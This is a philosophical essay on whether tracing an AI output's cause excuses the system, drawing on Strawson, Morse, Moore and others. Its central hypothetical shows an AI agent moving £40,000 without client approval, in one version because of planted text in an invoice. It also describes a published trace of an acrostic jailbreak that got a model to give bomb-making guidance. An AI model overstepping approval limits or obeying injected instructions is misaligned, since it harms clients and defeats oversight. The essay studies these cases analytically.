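# Whether a causal explanation of an AI output removes the system's responsibility for it

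## What it means to hold an AI system responsible for an output

In moral philosophy and law, responsibility for an AI system's outputs concerns whom, or what, people may properly blame when the system does harm. Most of the candidates are human: the developer, the firm that deployed the system, and the person who typed the request. A narrower question is whether the system itself is responsible. Developers can often trace a harmful output to a cause, such as a hostile instruction in a web page or a bad round of training, and it is disputable whether finding that cause clears the system. A causal explanation, in this report, is any account of what brought an output about, whether it concerns circuits inside the network or the wording of a prompt. People have offered causal explanations of their own conduct for much longer, and moral philosophers have written a good deal about which of them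 clear a person of blame, and for what.

### One transfer, four histories

Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays its clients' bills with an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software through which it can act. The firm's rule is that a client must approve every payment. One afternoon the agent moves £40,000 out of a client's account to settle an invoice that the client has not approved. The bank record looks the same whichever of these histories lies behind it:

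- A. The invoice contained a line of planted text, too faint for a human reader to notice, instructing any AI agent to pay at once and skip approval.
- B. The firm, as a customer of the model's developer, had earlier given the model extra training on examples that rewarded speed over checking.
- C. The agent's instructions stated that the account was a test account with no real money in it. This was false.
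- D. Nothing unusual happened. The agent takes the same sort of unapproved step across its ordinary tasks, sending letters nobody has signed off and closing files that are still in use.

A developer could give a causal explanation in each of these histories. Even D has causes somewhere in how the developer trained the model, though no event stands out. The case therefore raises the questions of whether a causal explanation excuses the system at all and, if some causes do, whether the tests people apply to one another's excuses can sort A, B, C and D.

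### What "the system" refers to

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes what text should come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and changes the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and some let customers do their own fine-tuning, as in B.

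Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and the text it receives steers its output. The firm writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before every task. A user adds a request, called the user input. Tools let the model open files or make payments, and whatever a tool returns reaches the model as more text. Markers show where each part came from, but all of it enters one sequence, so a sentence inside an invoice can affect the output much as a sentence from the firm would.

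The histories differ in which part of the system they affected. In A, the planted line came in through the tool that opens invoices. In B, the extra training changed the weights. In C, the false statement was in the system prompt. Removing the invoice returns the agent in A to its earlier state, but nothing that simple would undo the change in B.

This makes "the system" ambiguous. It can mean the weights, the weights together with their standing instructions (roughly what the bookkeeping firm set up and relies on), or the character that the model presents, perhaps a courteous and careful assistant with a name. A different prompt could replace that character with another one running on the same weights.

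The answer depends on what counts as "the system". In C, if the system is the weights, the false statement came from outside, like a lie told to an employee. If the system includes its instructions, the falsehood was part of the system, and it is hard to say that somebody misled it. In B, the tendency to skip checks belongs to the weights as they stood that afternoon, though the developer may reply that "the system" is the earlier set of weights it supplied. In D, if the character describes itself as careful but the agent keeps acting without approval, the transfer is inconsistent with the character but entirely consistent with the weights. None of these readings is right for every purpose, but "the fine-tuning did it, not the system" has no definite meaning until the speaker picks one, and an argument that changes readings halfway through does not establish its conclusion.

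### Causing an outcome and being responsible for it

The word "responsible" also has more than one sense. It can simply mean "caused", as in "the frost was responsible for the burst pipe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this causal responsibility from moral responsibility with two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who does meet them may flip a switch and cause an explosion that she had no reason to expect, but it is doubtful that she is to blame for it.

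Even the causal report involves selecting some causes over others. The weights, the invoice, the payment tool and the firm's decision to let software make payments all contributed to the transfer. Del Corral (2015), in *Excuses and exemptions*, argues that causation is too broad a relation to ground responsibility, which depends instead on an agent's place in the explanation of the outcome. Explanations pick out some causes against a background that includes expectations about how things ought to go. That is why a forgotten promise to water the plants explains their death, while the inaction of everyone else in town does not. On this account, the statement "the planted text caused the transfer" already rests on a view of what one could expect of the agent. A security engineer who expects some invoices to contain hostile text may instead say the cause was that the model did not disregard it.

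Moral responsibility has more than one sense. Discussions of these senses usually start with an exchange between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf objected to theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", the values they act on and endorse. She argued that if a brutal childhood produced those values, such theories support only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied in 1996 by distinguishing attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses what she values and where she stands, and Watson thought that assessing her on this basis was far from superficial. Holding her accountable also involves making demands on her and treating her adversely if she fails to meet them. Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* is that someone is accountable for an action if others may fairly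 sanction her for it.

Questions of fairness therefore arise with accountability, and a person's past can affect how accountable they are even when their conduct is clearly attributable to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson allowed that dreadful early circumstances might soften accountability for conduct that plainly expresses the agent's values. In History B, one could likewise grant that haste is now a standing disposition of the model, so that the transfer is attributable to it, and still think that the customer's training counts against holding the model accountable. Philosophers known as attributionists would disagree, because they hold that attributability is enough for blame and reject excuses that appeal to how a character was formed.

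David Shoemaker added a third sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). An agent is answerable for something if others can demand her reasons for it. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others. An agent may have one of these capacities and lack another, and so be responsible in only one sense. Shoemaker gives the example of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He thinks her care reflects her character but rests on no reasons she could be asked to defend.

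Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same title, rejects the three-way division. She doubts the example of the mother because a mother who had given up her son at birth would presumably not feel the same way, which suggests that a shared history supplies the reasons for caring. In her view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to another person, and attributability without answerability is not responsibility at all. She concedes that she sees no rational way to settle who is right about the mother.

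The AI agent in D shows a stable pattern across many tasks, which might count as something like character, but it is much less clear whether any judgment about reasons lies behind the pattern. If Shoemaker is right, the transfer in D might be attributable to the system even if nobody could sensibly ask the system to answer for it. If Smith is right, the system is not responsible for the transfer unless someone could sensibly ask it to answer for it.

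Smith also points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since it would make no sense to ask anyone to justify her height. "Why did you move the money?" can be a request for either an explanation or a justification. The answer "There was planted text in the invoice" explains the transfer, but further argument is needed to establish whether it also justifies the transfer or shows that asking for a justification was inappropriate.

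### Justification, excuse and exemption

J. L. Austin, whom del Corral quotes, distinguished two of the ways people can reply to an accusation of wrongdoing. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only partial responsibility or none. *The Power of Excuses* illustrates the difference with examples. In one, a villain threatens to kill a man's child unless the man compliments the villain's hideous sweater, so the man lies. His lie is justified and needs no excuse. In another, police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and an innocent person goes to prison. The threats were serious but did not make the lie permissible, so the witness did wrong but may still have an excuse.

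The same paper distinguishes both of these from a more basic reply, that the person did not act at all. If a murderer drugs a woman, wraps her fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger, she does not need an excuse for the killing. Someone defending the agent in history A might want to argue similarly that the attacker made the payment and the agent was only the means.

An exemption, by contrast, concerns the agent more than the act. The distinction goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which still shapes most work on blame. Strawson began with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. If someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way.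 Strawson then sorted the considerations that soften or remove resentment into two groups.

The first group includes pleas such as "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "It was the only way". Others may still demand goodwill from the agent, and the plea shows that he could have had it and still caused the injury. Pleas in the second group are reasons to see the agent himself differently. Some describe a temporary state, such as great strain or post-hypnotic suggestion. The more important ones present him as undeveloped or deranged, as when people say that he is only a child. Strawson thought that people then tend to give up resentment for an "objective attitude", in which they see the agent as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained".

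In 1987, Watson introduced the terms "excuses" for Strawson's first group and "exemptions" for the second. The first term fits imperfectly, because the group includes "It was the only way", which is closer to a justification. Del Corral defines the terms differently. For her, an exemption is anything that weakens the agent's place in the explanation of the outcome, which can include outside circumstances acting on a capable agent. An excuse accepts the explanation and contests the moral verdict. By her definition, the planted text in A would count as an exemption. The narrower usage, in which an exemption takes an agent out of the class of those whom anyone can blame, is more common. It separates the claim that this transfer should not count against the system from the claim that nothing the system does could ever count against it, and the two are easy to confuse in the case of AI.

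Strawson was writing about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He argued that neither group of pleas depends on it. Determinism does not imply that everyone who injures another person does so unknowingly. And people adopt the objective attitude towards a deranged person because he is incapacitated for ordinary relationships, not because they have concluded that his behaviour has causes. This is an early and influential argument against the causal theory of excuse, which holds that outside causes excuse people simply because they are causes.

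Strawson said that people can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity about how someone works. An engineer who traces the transfer to a set of training examples takes this attitude towards the agent. She would trace it the same way whether or not the agent was a fit target of blame, so finding the cause is not evidence that the agent is exempt.

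Strawson's account of excuses needs correcting on one point. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Kelly objects that for him, and for R. Jay Wallace after him, a good excuse shows that the agent did nothing wrong. She argues that plenty of excused conduct is still wrong, as when an exhausted parent yells at a child or a soldier shoots a civilian on a superior's orders. These people act intentionally and without justification, but others may reasonably blame them less, or not at all. *The Power of Excuses* reaches a related conclusion, that excuses change how others may respond to a wrong without making every response inappropriate. Both papers seem right about the transfer. The client has lost £40,000 that she never agreed to spend, so she has a complaint in all four histories, even if the agent has an excuse. Since excuses come in degrees, the agent need not be either fully to blame or fully excused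 in each history.

Strawson's lists can be used to sort the cases roughly. C looks like "He hadn't realized", an ordinary excuse. A could go in either group, depending on whether planted text is more like a push or a post-hypnotic suggestion. For B the nearest entry is "His mind has been systematically perverted", which Strawson puts among the pleas that change how others see the agent. A developer who blames the customer's fine-tuning may be conceding more than she intends, because that kind of plea covers everything the model does after the training, not only the one transfer. D matches nothing on either list, unless AI systems in general belong with young children, in which case A, B and C would need no excuse either.

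## Why having a cause is not by itself an excuse

Since all four transfers had causes, a developer might hope to avoid sorting A, B, C and D at all. She could argue that the system chose none of those causes and that nobody should blame it for what they produced. The general form of this argument is the causal theory of excuse, which *Underlying Theories of "Excuse"*, part of a criminal-law textbook, describes as potentially the broadest theory of excuse. Applied to a single act, it runs:

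1. Nobody is to blame for conduct that factors outside their control caused.
2. Factors outside this person's control caused this act.
3. So this person is not to blame for it.

The theory seems to fit excuses that almost everyone accepts. If a driver has a seizure without warning and hits a cyclist, she is not to blame, and a natural explanation is that the seizure caused the collision and she had no control over the seizure.

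The legal philosopher Michael Moore made the standard objection in "Causation and the Excuses" (1985). Every act has causes that go back to things the person had no control over, such as her genes or the household she grew up in. Premise 2 is therefore true of every act, so premises 1 and 2 together would excuse everyone for everything. A driver who hits a cyclist because she was late and ran a red light would have as good an excuse as the driver with the seizure.

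A defender of the theory could reply that only some acts have causes of this sort. According to Moore's notes, the criminologist Sheldon Glueck tried to quantify this idea in 1962. He estimated that the average adult has a "free-choosing capacity" of 50 to 65 per cent, compared with 30 to 45 per cent for a psychopath and 10 per cent for a "feeble-minded" person. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

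The defender could instead say that all acts have causes but only some causes excuse. This is more plausible, but it requires a principle for telling which causes excuse. Suppose a seizure excuses the driver because it moves her body whatever she intends. Then her excuse is that her intentions made no difference, and the theory no longer treats having a cause as the excuse.

Sceptics about responsibility use the same reasoning in the other direction. They start from the excuses everyone accepts, infer that these work because the conduct was caused, and extend the result to all conduct. Moore calls this the "beach-head argument". If something other than causation better explains why the accepted excuses work, the argument loses its starting point, although this does not prove that anybody is responsible.

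### Morse on what excuses people

Stephen Morse, who teaches law and psychiatry at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the belief that causation excuses the "fundamental psycholegal error". In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), he imagines a writer who turns on her lamp because it is getting dark. Later she eats something because she worked through dinner and is hungry. Each act has an obvious cause, but nobody would think the cause makes her less responsible for it.

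An unusual cause is not by itself an excuse either. Morse says a court will convict someone whose brain tumour affected his behaviour if he acted rationally and with the intention the crime requires, but it will excuse someone who is incapable of rational conduct even if doctors find nothing wrong with his brain. Children are excused because they are not yet fully rational, and it would be strange to say that their behaviour is "more caused" than an adult's.

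Morse (2008), in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*, thinks that two conditions do excuse. The main one is a lack of rational capacity, the general capacity to grasp good reasons and be guided by them. Someone who has this capacity but fails to use it remains responsible, as most people do when they act foolishly. The other is compulsion. Sometimes this is literal, as when a stronger person forces someone's arm against a bystander's head, and then there is no act to excuse. In other cases, the person acts intentionally but faces a terrible choice, such as killing someone or dying.

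In *Culpability and control*, Morse (1994) lists nine ways a person's leg might rise although he would strongly prefer to keep it still. In one, somebody taps his knee and triggers a reflex. In another, somebody much stronger pulls the leg up. The rest include a death threat, a drug that makes him hallucinate a rabid dog, a post-hypnotic suggestion, and an offer of something he wants more than to keep still. The person could say "I couldn't help it" in almost any of these cases, but Morse argues that only the reflex and the pull involve no action, and that any excuse in the other seven needs its own justification. Morse calls the temptation to treat them all like the reflex the "lure of mechanism". The developer who says that the planted text "made" the agent pay may be giving in to this temptation.

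### The case for the causal theory

Kaye, in *Resurrecting the Causal Theory of the Excuses*, thinks critics dismissed the theory too quickly because they assume that anyone who accepts a causal account of some human acts must accept one for all of them. Kaye says people do not think this way and have good reason not to, since causal accounts of conduct threaten their sense of control over their lives and can corrupt their attitudes towards others. People therefore accept such accounts warily, case by case, without drawing any general conclusion about human action. Kaye calls this "provisional determinism". If judges and legislators share this attitude, they can consistently hold that forces beyond a person's control caused one act while leaving the question open for others.

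Kaye also criticizes compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even for acts that earlier causes determined. He thinks it makes blame a matter of luck, since people did not choose the causes that shaped them. He adds that its criteria for blame are artificial, and that a criminal law based on it is morally complacent, slow to respond to discoveries about behaviour, and resistant to criticism of social conditions.

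Kaye (2015), in *Excuses in Exile*, imagines two versions of a case in which he has killed someone. In one, a mental disease left him without a substantial capacity to appreciate that the killing was wrong. In the other, his father abused him throughout his childhood, which left him much more prone to violence. Kaye argues that both facts matter ethically. On Morse's account, the disease could excuse him, but the abuse could do so only if it had damaged his capacity to reason or put him under compulsion.

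Kennefick (2025) offers a more cautious version in *Bounded Causal Theory*, combining causal theory with the usual focus on capacity to support partial excuses. She responds to the objections that everyone would have an excuse, that many people in similar circumstances commit no crime, and that a link between circumstance and crime is hard to prove. A universal excuse is less alarming if it only reduces blame, but someone still has to decide which circumstances count.

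Kaye's provisional determinism is plausible as psychology and may describe how courts behave, but it is less convincing as an account of who deserves blame. If the driver who ran the red light also acted from causes beyond her control, it seems unfair to blame her merely because nobody has looked into them. Kaye's approach also has an odd consequence for AI, because people are reluctant to accept causal accounts of one another but most have no such reluctance about software. Someone who applied it to the bookkeeping agent would probably accept a causal account of all four transfers immediately, and so would get no help in telling them apart.

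The psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen raised a different challenge in "For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything" (2004). They thought the law's official tests could survive any discovery about the brain, but most people's support for punishment depends on a belief that the mind is free of physical causes. In their example, scientists engineer the genes and environment of a man called Mr Puppet to make him a particular type of person. Many people would hesitate to blame him for his crimes. But another man could have the same genes and environment by chance, and it is hard to see why he should be any more to blame. Since everyone is a product of genes and environment, the same doubt applies to everyone. Greene and Cohen expected vivid scientific explanations to gradually change people's intuitions about who deserves punishment.

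Morse, in *Actions Speak Louder than Images*, agrees with them about people's intuitions but thinks those intuitions are mistaken. If Mr Puppet and his double are both rational, both are responsible. Blaming neither would mean blaming nobody, which conflicts with existing law and morality.

This reply will not persuade someone who is willing to blame nobody. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues, partly from four cases about manipulation, that no one deserves blame simply for having done wrong. He would keep blame that aims to protect people, repair relationships or help the wrongdoer improve. *Against compatibilism* (2004) argues against Morse's separation of causation from compulsion. On this view, if conditions outside a person's control and the laws of nature together make every choice inevitable, they ultimately compel every choice. J. G. Moore, a different Moore, makes the weaker claim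 that such views are plausible enough for legal scholars to let scepticism affect what they say about punishment.

### Moore's criticism of Morse

Michael Moore agrees with Morse that causation does not excuse, but in a later paper he calls Morse's defence of this claim incomplete. The defence appeals only to existing legal practice, in which courts ask whether a defendant acted intentionally, was rational or was threatened, and never have to decide whether her will was free. A sceptic can agree with all this and still ask whether the practice is fair. Moore says that only a worked-out compatibilism can answer this.

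The hardest part is saying what it means for someone to have been able to do otherwise. In 1912 G. E. Moore discussed the proposal that a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. Roderick Chisholm objected that this condition might be true of a person who was unable to make that choice. Michael McKenna gives the example of a girl who fears blond dogs so deeply that she cannot want to touch one. If someone offers her a blond puppy and a black one, she would pick up the blond one if she wanted to. But she cannot want to, so it seems wrong to say that she could have picked it up. In his version of the proposal, adapted from Donald Davidson, Michael Moore asks whether the person would have chosen differently if she had wanted to badly enough.

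Morse has mostly stayed out of this debate. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023), he calls it a "dialectical stalemate" and a fruitless distraction from the law.

Moore seems right that this leaves the sceptic unanswered, but that does not help the developer. If the sceptics are right, nobody deserves blame for the transfer in A, including the attacker who planted the text. On that view, the agent was blameless before anyone opened the invoice, so finding the text did not change whether it was to blame. If the compatibilists are right, the planted text excuses the agent only if it took away something that responsibility requires, and the developer still has to say what that was.

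### Tracing what a model did

A neural network's outputs clearly have causes. An engineer who has a model's weights, its input text and a record of any random choices among likely next words can in principle repeat the calculation and log every number in it.

She could do this for the transfers in A, B, C and D, and for a payment that the agent correctly held back the day before because the client had not approved it. The logs would be equally complete in every case. If a complete trace were an excuse, the agent would have the same excuse in all four histories. By the same reasoning, it would deserve no credit for holding back the earlier payment.

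Moore and Morse treat it as a serious objection to the causal theory that it would excuse everybody, but many people would be content to excuse every AI system. Morse himself would probably deny that an AI system needs an excuse. In *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility*, Morse (2011) writes that machines "may cause harm, but they cannot do wrong". This raises the question of why we shouldn't reject the causal theory for people but keep it for machines.

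Human acts have causes too, so the view that having a cause excuses machines but not people must rest on some further difference between them. Perhaps machines are not conscious, or do not really act for reasons. If such a difference excuses the agent, it does so whether or not the engineer can trace what caused the output.

Nobody could follow an explanation made up of billions of logged numbers, so researchers look for simpler ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024, produced several outputs. They built a stand-in for the model with parts that were easier to interpret, and used it to map which "features", patterns of activity that roughly correspond to concepts, contributed to a particular word. They then suppressed or strengthened some features in the original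 model to check whether the output changed as they had predicted from the map.

One of their traces concerns a trick for getting around the model's safety training. A user supplied four harmless words whose initials spell "bomb", then asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The model would ordinarily refuse a plain request for this information, but here it wrote the word, gave brief instructions, and only then said it could not help.

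The trace suggests that separate pathways supplied the letters, and that the model did not represent the request as one about bombs until it had already written the word. The features that normally lead to a refusal were therefore not active in time. Even after the word appeared, other features pushed the model towards continuing a grammatical and coherent sentence, and it refused only when it began a new one.

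The closest human excuse for producing the word itself is "I didn't realise what I was spelling". That excuse does not fit the instructions so well, since the word was already there to be read by then. A person who saw where his sentence was going and finished it for the sake of the grammar would have a poor excuse, unless he really could not stop. The trace is relevant to blame because it gives evidence about what information was available and what controlled the output at each point. A trace of an ordinary, direct answer to a dangerous question could be just as detailed and suggest no excuse.

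Even this evidence is limited. The map shows a simplified stand-in for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Reasons at work and reasons bypassed

Some causal explanations cite the agent's reasons, and others show that the reasons made no difference. Suppose a driver turns back because a sign tells her that the bridge ahead is down. The sign caused her to turn by giving her a reason. Suppose instead that somebody uses an electrode in her brain to make her arms turn the wheel. She would have turned whatever she believed about the bridge. Philosophers say that such a cause bypasses her reasons.

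Daniel Dennett argued in "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973) that one can explain a chess computer's move from its physical state, from the design of its program, or by taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player and working out which move would best serve its goals given its information. A physical explanation of the move does not make the intentional explanation false. People tend to look for mechanical explanations of human behaviour when it has stopped making sense, for instance after a brain injury, which may be why a mechanical explanation so easily seems to show that reason was absent.

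Knowing the mechanism can still be useful. In *Neuroscience and Normativity*, Hirstein (2021) expects brain science to eventually distinguish acts that came from "the normal machinery of intentional action" from acts that did not. One of his examples is Tourette's syndrome, where differences in brain networks may make people less able to inhibit certain movements. He also allows that people might want to hold an autonomous robot responsible without thinking it conscious, if information about its situation and its own "values" could influence what it did.

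Talk of a machine's reasons may be only a convenient fiction. Some philosophers read Dennett's intentional stance this way, and Moore regards fictionalism as one of the less plausible ways to rescue responsibility. The worry is pressing for the bookkeeping agent because an engineer can describe the transfer in A in two ways. She can say that the planted characters changed certain activations, which raised the probability of the payment command. She can also say that the agent took the planted line for a genuine instruction and paid because of it. If the mechanical description were enough to show that the agent's reasons were bypassed, the same would be true of every output the agent ever produced, and this view would amount to the causal theory.

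The distinction is more useful if it is about what the payment depended on. The firm could rerun A with the planted line still in the invoice, but with an email from the client disputing the bill, and then again with the amount raised to £4 million. If the agent pays every time, there is little evidence that it was weighing reasons for and against paying. If it stops when it reads the client's email, its handling of reasons affected the outcome, and its mistake in the original case looks more like bad judgment about whom to obey. Engineers could also look in the model for a feature that represents missing approval. If the feature was active but suppressing it made no difference to the output, it probably had no influence on the payment.

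The results might well be mixed. The agent could stop when the payment is £4 million but ignore the client's email, which would mean it responds to the size of the payment but not to the lack of consent. So we have to specify which reasons an explanation shows were bypassed, and how thoroughly. C would probably give a different result from A on this test. If the agent paid because its instructions said the money was not real, correcting that one statement should change what it does.

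D is a harder case. Further runs might show that the absence of approval makes no difference to the agent in any of its tasks. That reason then has no influence on the transfer, just as it might have none in A, but it would be strange to excuse the agent because it never considers approval. Hirstein says that people are negligent when certain controlling mental processes fail to occur, and people often blame one another for such failures. To clear the agent in D, someone would have to argue that it cannot respond to the reason at all, which is closer to an exemption than to an excuse.

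## Whether an AI system has any responsibility that could be removed

If AI systems are exempt, meaning that nobody can properly blame them for anything, then the planted text in A did not excuse the bookkeeping agent, because there was no blame to remove. A developer who points to the text would be right that the agent is not to blame, but the text would not be the reason. She would be just as right to say this about D, where she has no unusual cause to point to. Offering the text as an excuse therefore commits her to thinking that the agent could have been to blame without it, which she may not want to accept.

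### Whether blame requires feeling

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms cannot be moral agents either because they also lack experiences. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. An algorithm might assign a numerical weight to each of its "values", but Véliz thinks that something without feelings cannot value anything, and that it cannot act for moral reasons without valuing something. On this view, the bookkeeping agent could give "get the client's approval" a very high weight and still not care whether the client approved.

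In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agents need not be conscious. In one of her examples, Cillian comes to understand disloyalty more fully when a close friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to reason about it and avoid being disloyal. She also points out that people often act morally from habit, or because they think an act is right, without any feeling to prompt them.

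These examples are not enough to answer Véliz. Cillian had never experienced disloyalty, but he had presumably been hurt in other ways and could draw on that. People who do the right thing from habit can also feel, even if they feel little at the time. Semler needs an example of a moral agent that has never felt anything, and she admits that this is hard to picture, since even the disputed cases, such as children and psychopaths, are conscious. Véliz has a similar problem, because even if every known moral agent has feelings, that does not prove that moral agency depends on them.

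*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives a different reason for requiring feeling. It argues that holding something responsible is pointless if other people's reactions cannot affect it, physically or mentally. Feeling is not sufficient, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them responsible for knocking over a vase. But the chapter treats it as necessary and concludes that holding present machines responsible would be absurd.

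### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues for exemption without relying on feeling. In outline:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments that it can justify or repudiate.
2. Such an agent needs "intrinsic intentionality" and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
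4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither of the things listed in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Someone who thinks she sees a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading.

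Keshet's main evidence is the way these models produce text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which might look like choosing. Keshet is right that randomness does not make anyone the author of an act. But someone who thinks the bookkeeping agent might be responsible can locate its choice, if it made one, in the calculation that made the payment command so probable. If the firm removed the random draw by setting the software to take the most probable token every time, it would be just as unclear whether the agent had chosen to pay.

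Keshet says this calculation reflects patterns in language and no grasp of meaning, because developers train the models only to predict the next token. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. This fairly describes pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates outputs and developers adjust its weights according to how well those outputs score. More generally, knowing what a process selected for does not tell us everything about what it produced. Natural selection favoured creatures that reproduced, and some of those creatures can now think about dogs. The training objective is therefore only weak evidence that language models lack such thoughts, though this does not show that they have them.

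He also says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern the models' behaviour. But Dennett's point about the chess computer applies here too, and explaining the behaviour by correlations need not rule out explaining it by reasons.

Keshet's example about promises is more convincing. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later produce a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. If the bookkeeping agent's assurance that it always seeks approval has no influence on what it does next, it is hard to accuse the agent of breaking a commitment. But people are inconsistent too, and the degree to which a system's statements constrain its later conduct could vary between systems. The example is a reason to exempt systems whose statements don't constrain their conduct, but not every system built on a transformer.

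### Answering for an output

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, claims that no improvement in a model's abilities could make it accountable, because accountability is not an ability. For him, making a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and stop taking one's word. People judge a model's outputs this way, but the model judges no one and bears no consequences when an output is wrong. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which models fine-tuned towards some tendency could describe it when asked. He counts this as a system modelling its own behaviour, which is different from answering for it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a place in the practice.

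This account makes exemption depend on human arrangements, which can be mistaken. A court that refuses to hear a woman's testimony because she is a woman is wrong partly because she is still able to answer for what she says. If so, abilities matter, and Fenoglio still has to say which ones would make it wrong to deny a machine a place in those arrangements.

One tribunal has already considered whether a chatbot could be legally responsible for what it told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. This was wrong, and another page of the website gave the correct policy. Air Canada refused to pay the difference and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British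 Columbia, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The tribunal only had to decide whether Air Canada owed Moffatt money, so its decision is weak evidence about whether a machine could be morally responsible. Even if the chatbot had been responsible, the airline would probably still have been liable, since employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

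### Knowing that the act is one's own

Some philosophers have examined the usual conditions for human responsibility to find out which ones a machine could not meet. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, begin with control, which they understand as the ability to notice morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. A machine could recognise a drowning person as humans do, by the shouting and waving arms, without a special detector for people in trouble.

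The other usual condition is knowledge. A responsible agent has to be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, what its consequences are, and what else she could do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that it is enough for this information to be available for reasoning and to guide what the agent does, even without any felt experience, as when an absent-minded driver gets home safely without thinking about the traffic. A machine can represent consequences and alternatives and classify acts as permissible or impermissible.

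They think the difficulty is being aware of an act as one's own. In their example, Marta has COVID-19, but a trick of the light makes her misread her test, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta does not realise that she is the Marta in question, she knows that someone is doing wrong but not that she is. She lacks a first-personal, or *de se*, thought, the kind she would express with the word "I". Learning more facts would not necessarily give her that thought. Two robots might know everything about the room they are in, including that one of them is beeping and the other is talking, yet neither could work out from this which one it was.

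Something similar could happen at the bookkeeping firm. Suppose it runs ten copies of the agent with a shared log, which records that copy 7 moved the £40,000. Copy 7 could read this and conclude that the transfer was wrong without realising that it had made the transfer itself. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that first-personal awareness consists in having a name or a tag, so telling it "you are copy 7" might not help. For the same reason, the agent's use of "I" in its messages is poor evidence of such awareness. It is also unclear what "I" would refer to, since "the system" could be the weights, the character or this particular copy.

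Whether a machine could have first-personal thoughts depends on what explains such thoughts. Some philosophers explain them by conscious experience, which would bring back much of the uncertainty about whether machines can feel. Sebastián has proposed that they originate in the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself in that way. They do not claim that any existing machine has first-personal thoughts.

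Their case is weaker when they discuss a real system. They answer the objection that machines cannot express moral meaning through their actions by pointing to conversations with GPT-3, a 2020 language model. But Keshet would expect a model to converse fluently about morality whether or not it was a moral agent.

### Corporations as a precedent

Courts and the public already hold some non-human entities responsible. List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a company can be an agent distinct from its members. He also argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make and act on judgments about right and wrong, has the information it needs to make them, and controls its choices. A company with an ethics committee and a compliance department may meet these conditions, and people can challenge its conduct and get a reasoned reply. List sees no reason in principle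 why an AI system could not meet the same conditions.

If List is right about companies, the handbook chapter's requirement of feeling looks too strong, because a fine can affect a company that feels no pain or pleasure of its own. An obvious objection is that companies respond to moral reasons only because the people in them do. List replies that only the response of the company as a whole matters, and that a machine might respond to moral reasons in some other way. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone has built a machine that does, and List did not think the AI systems of the time met his conditions.

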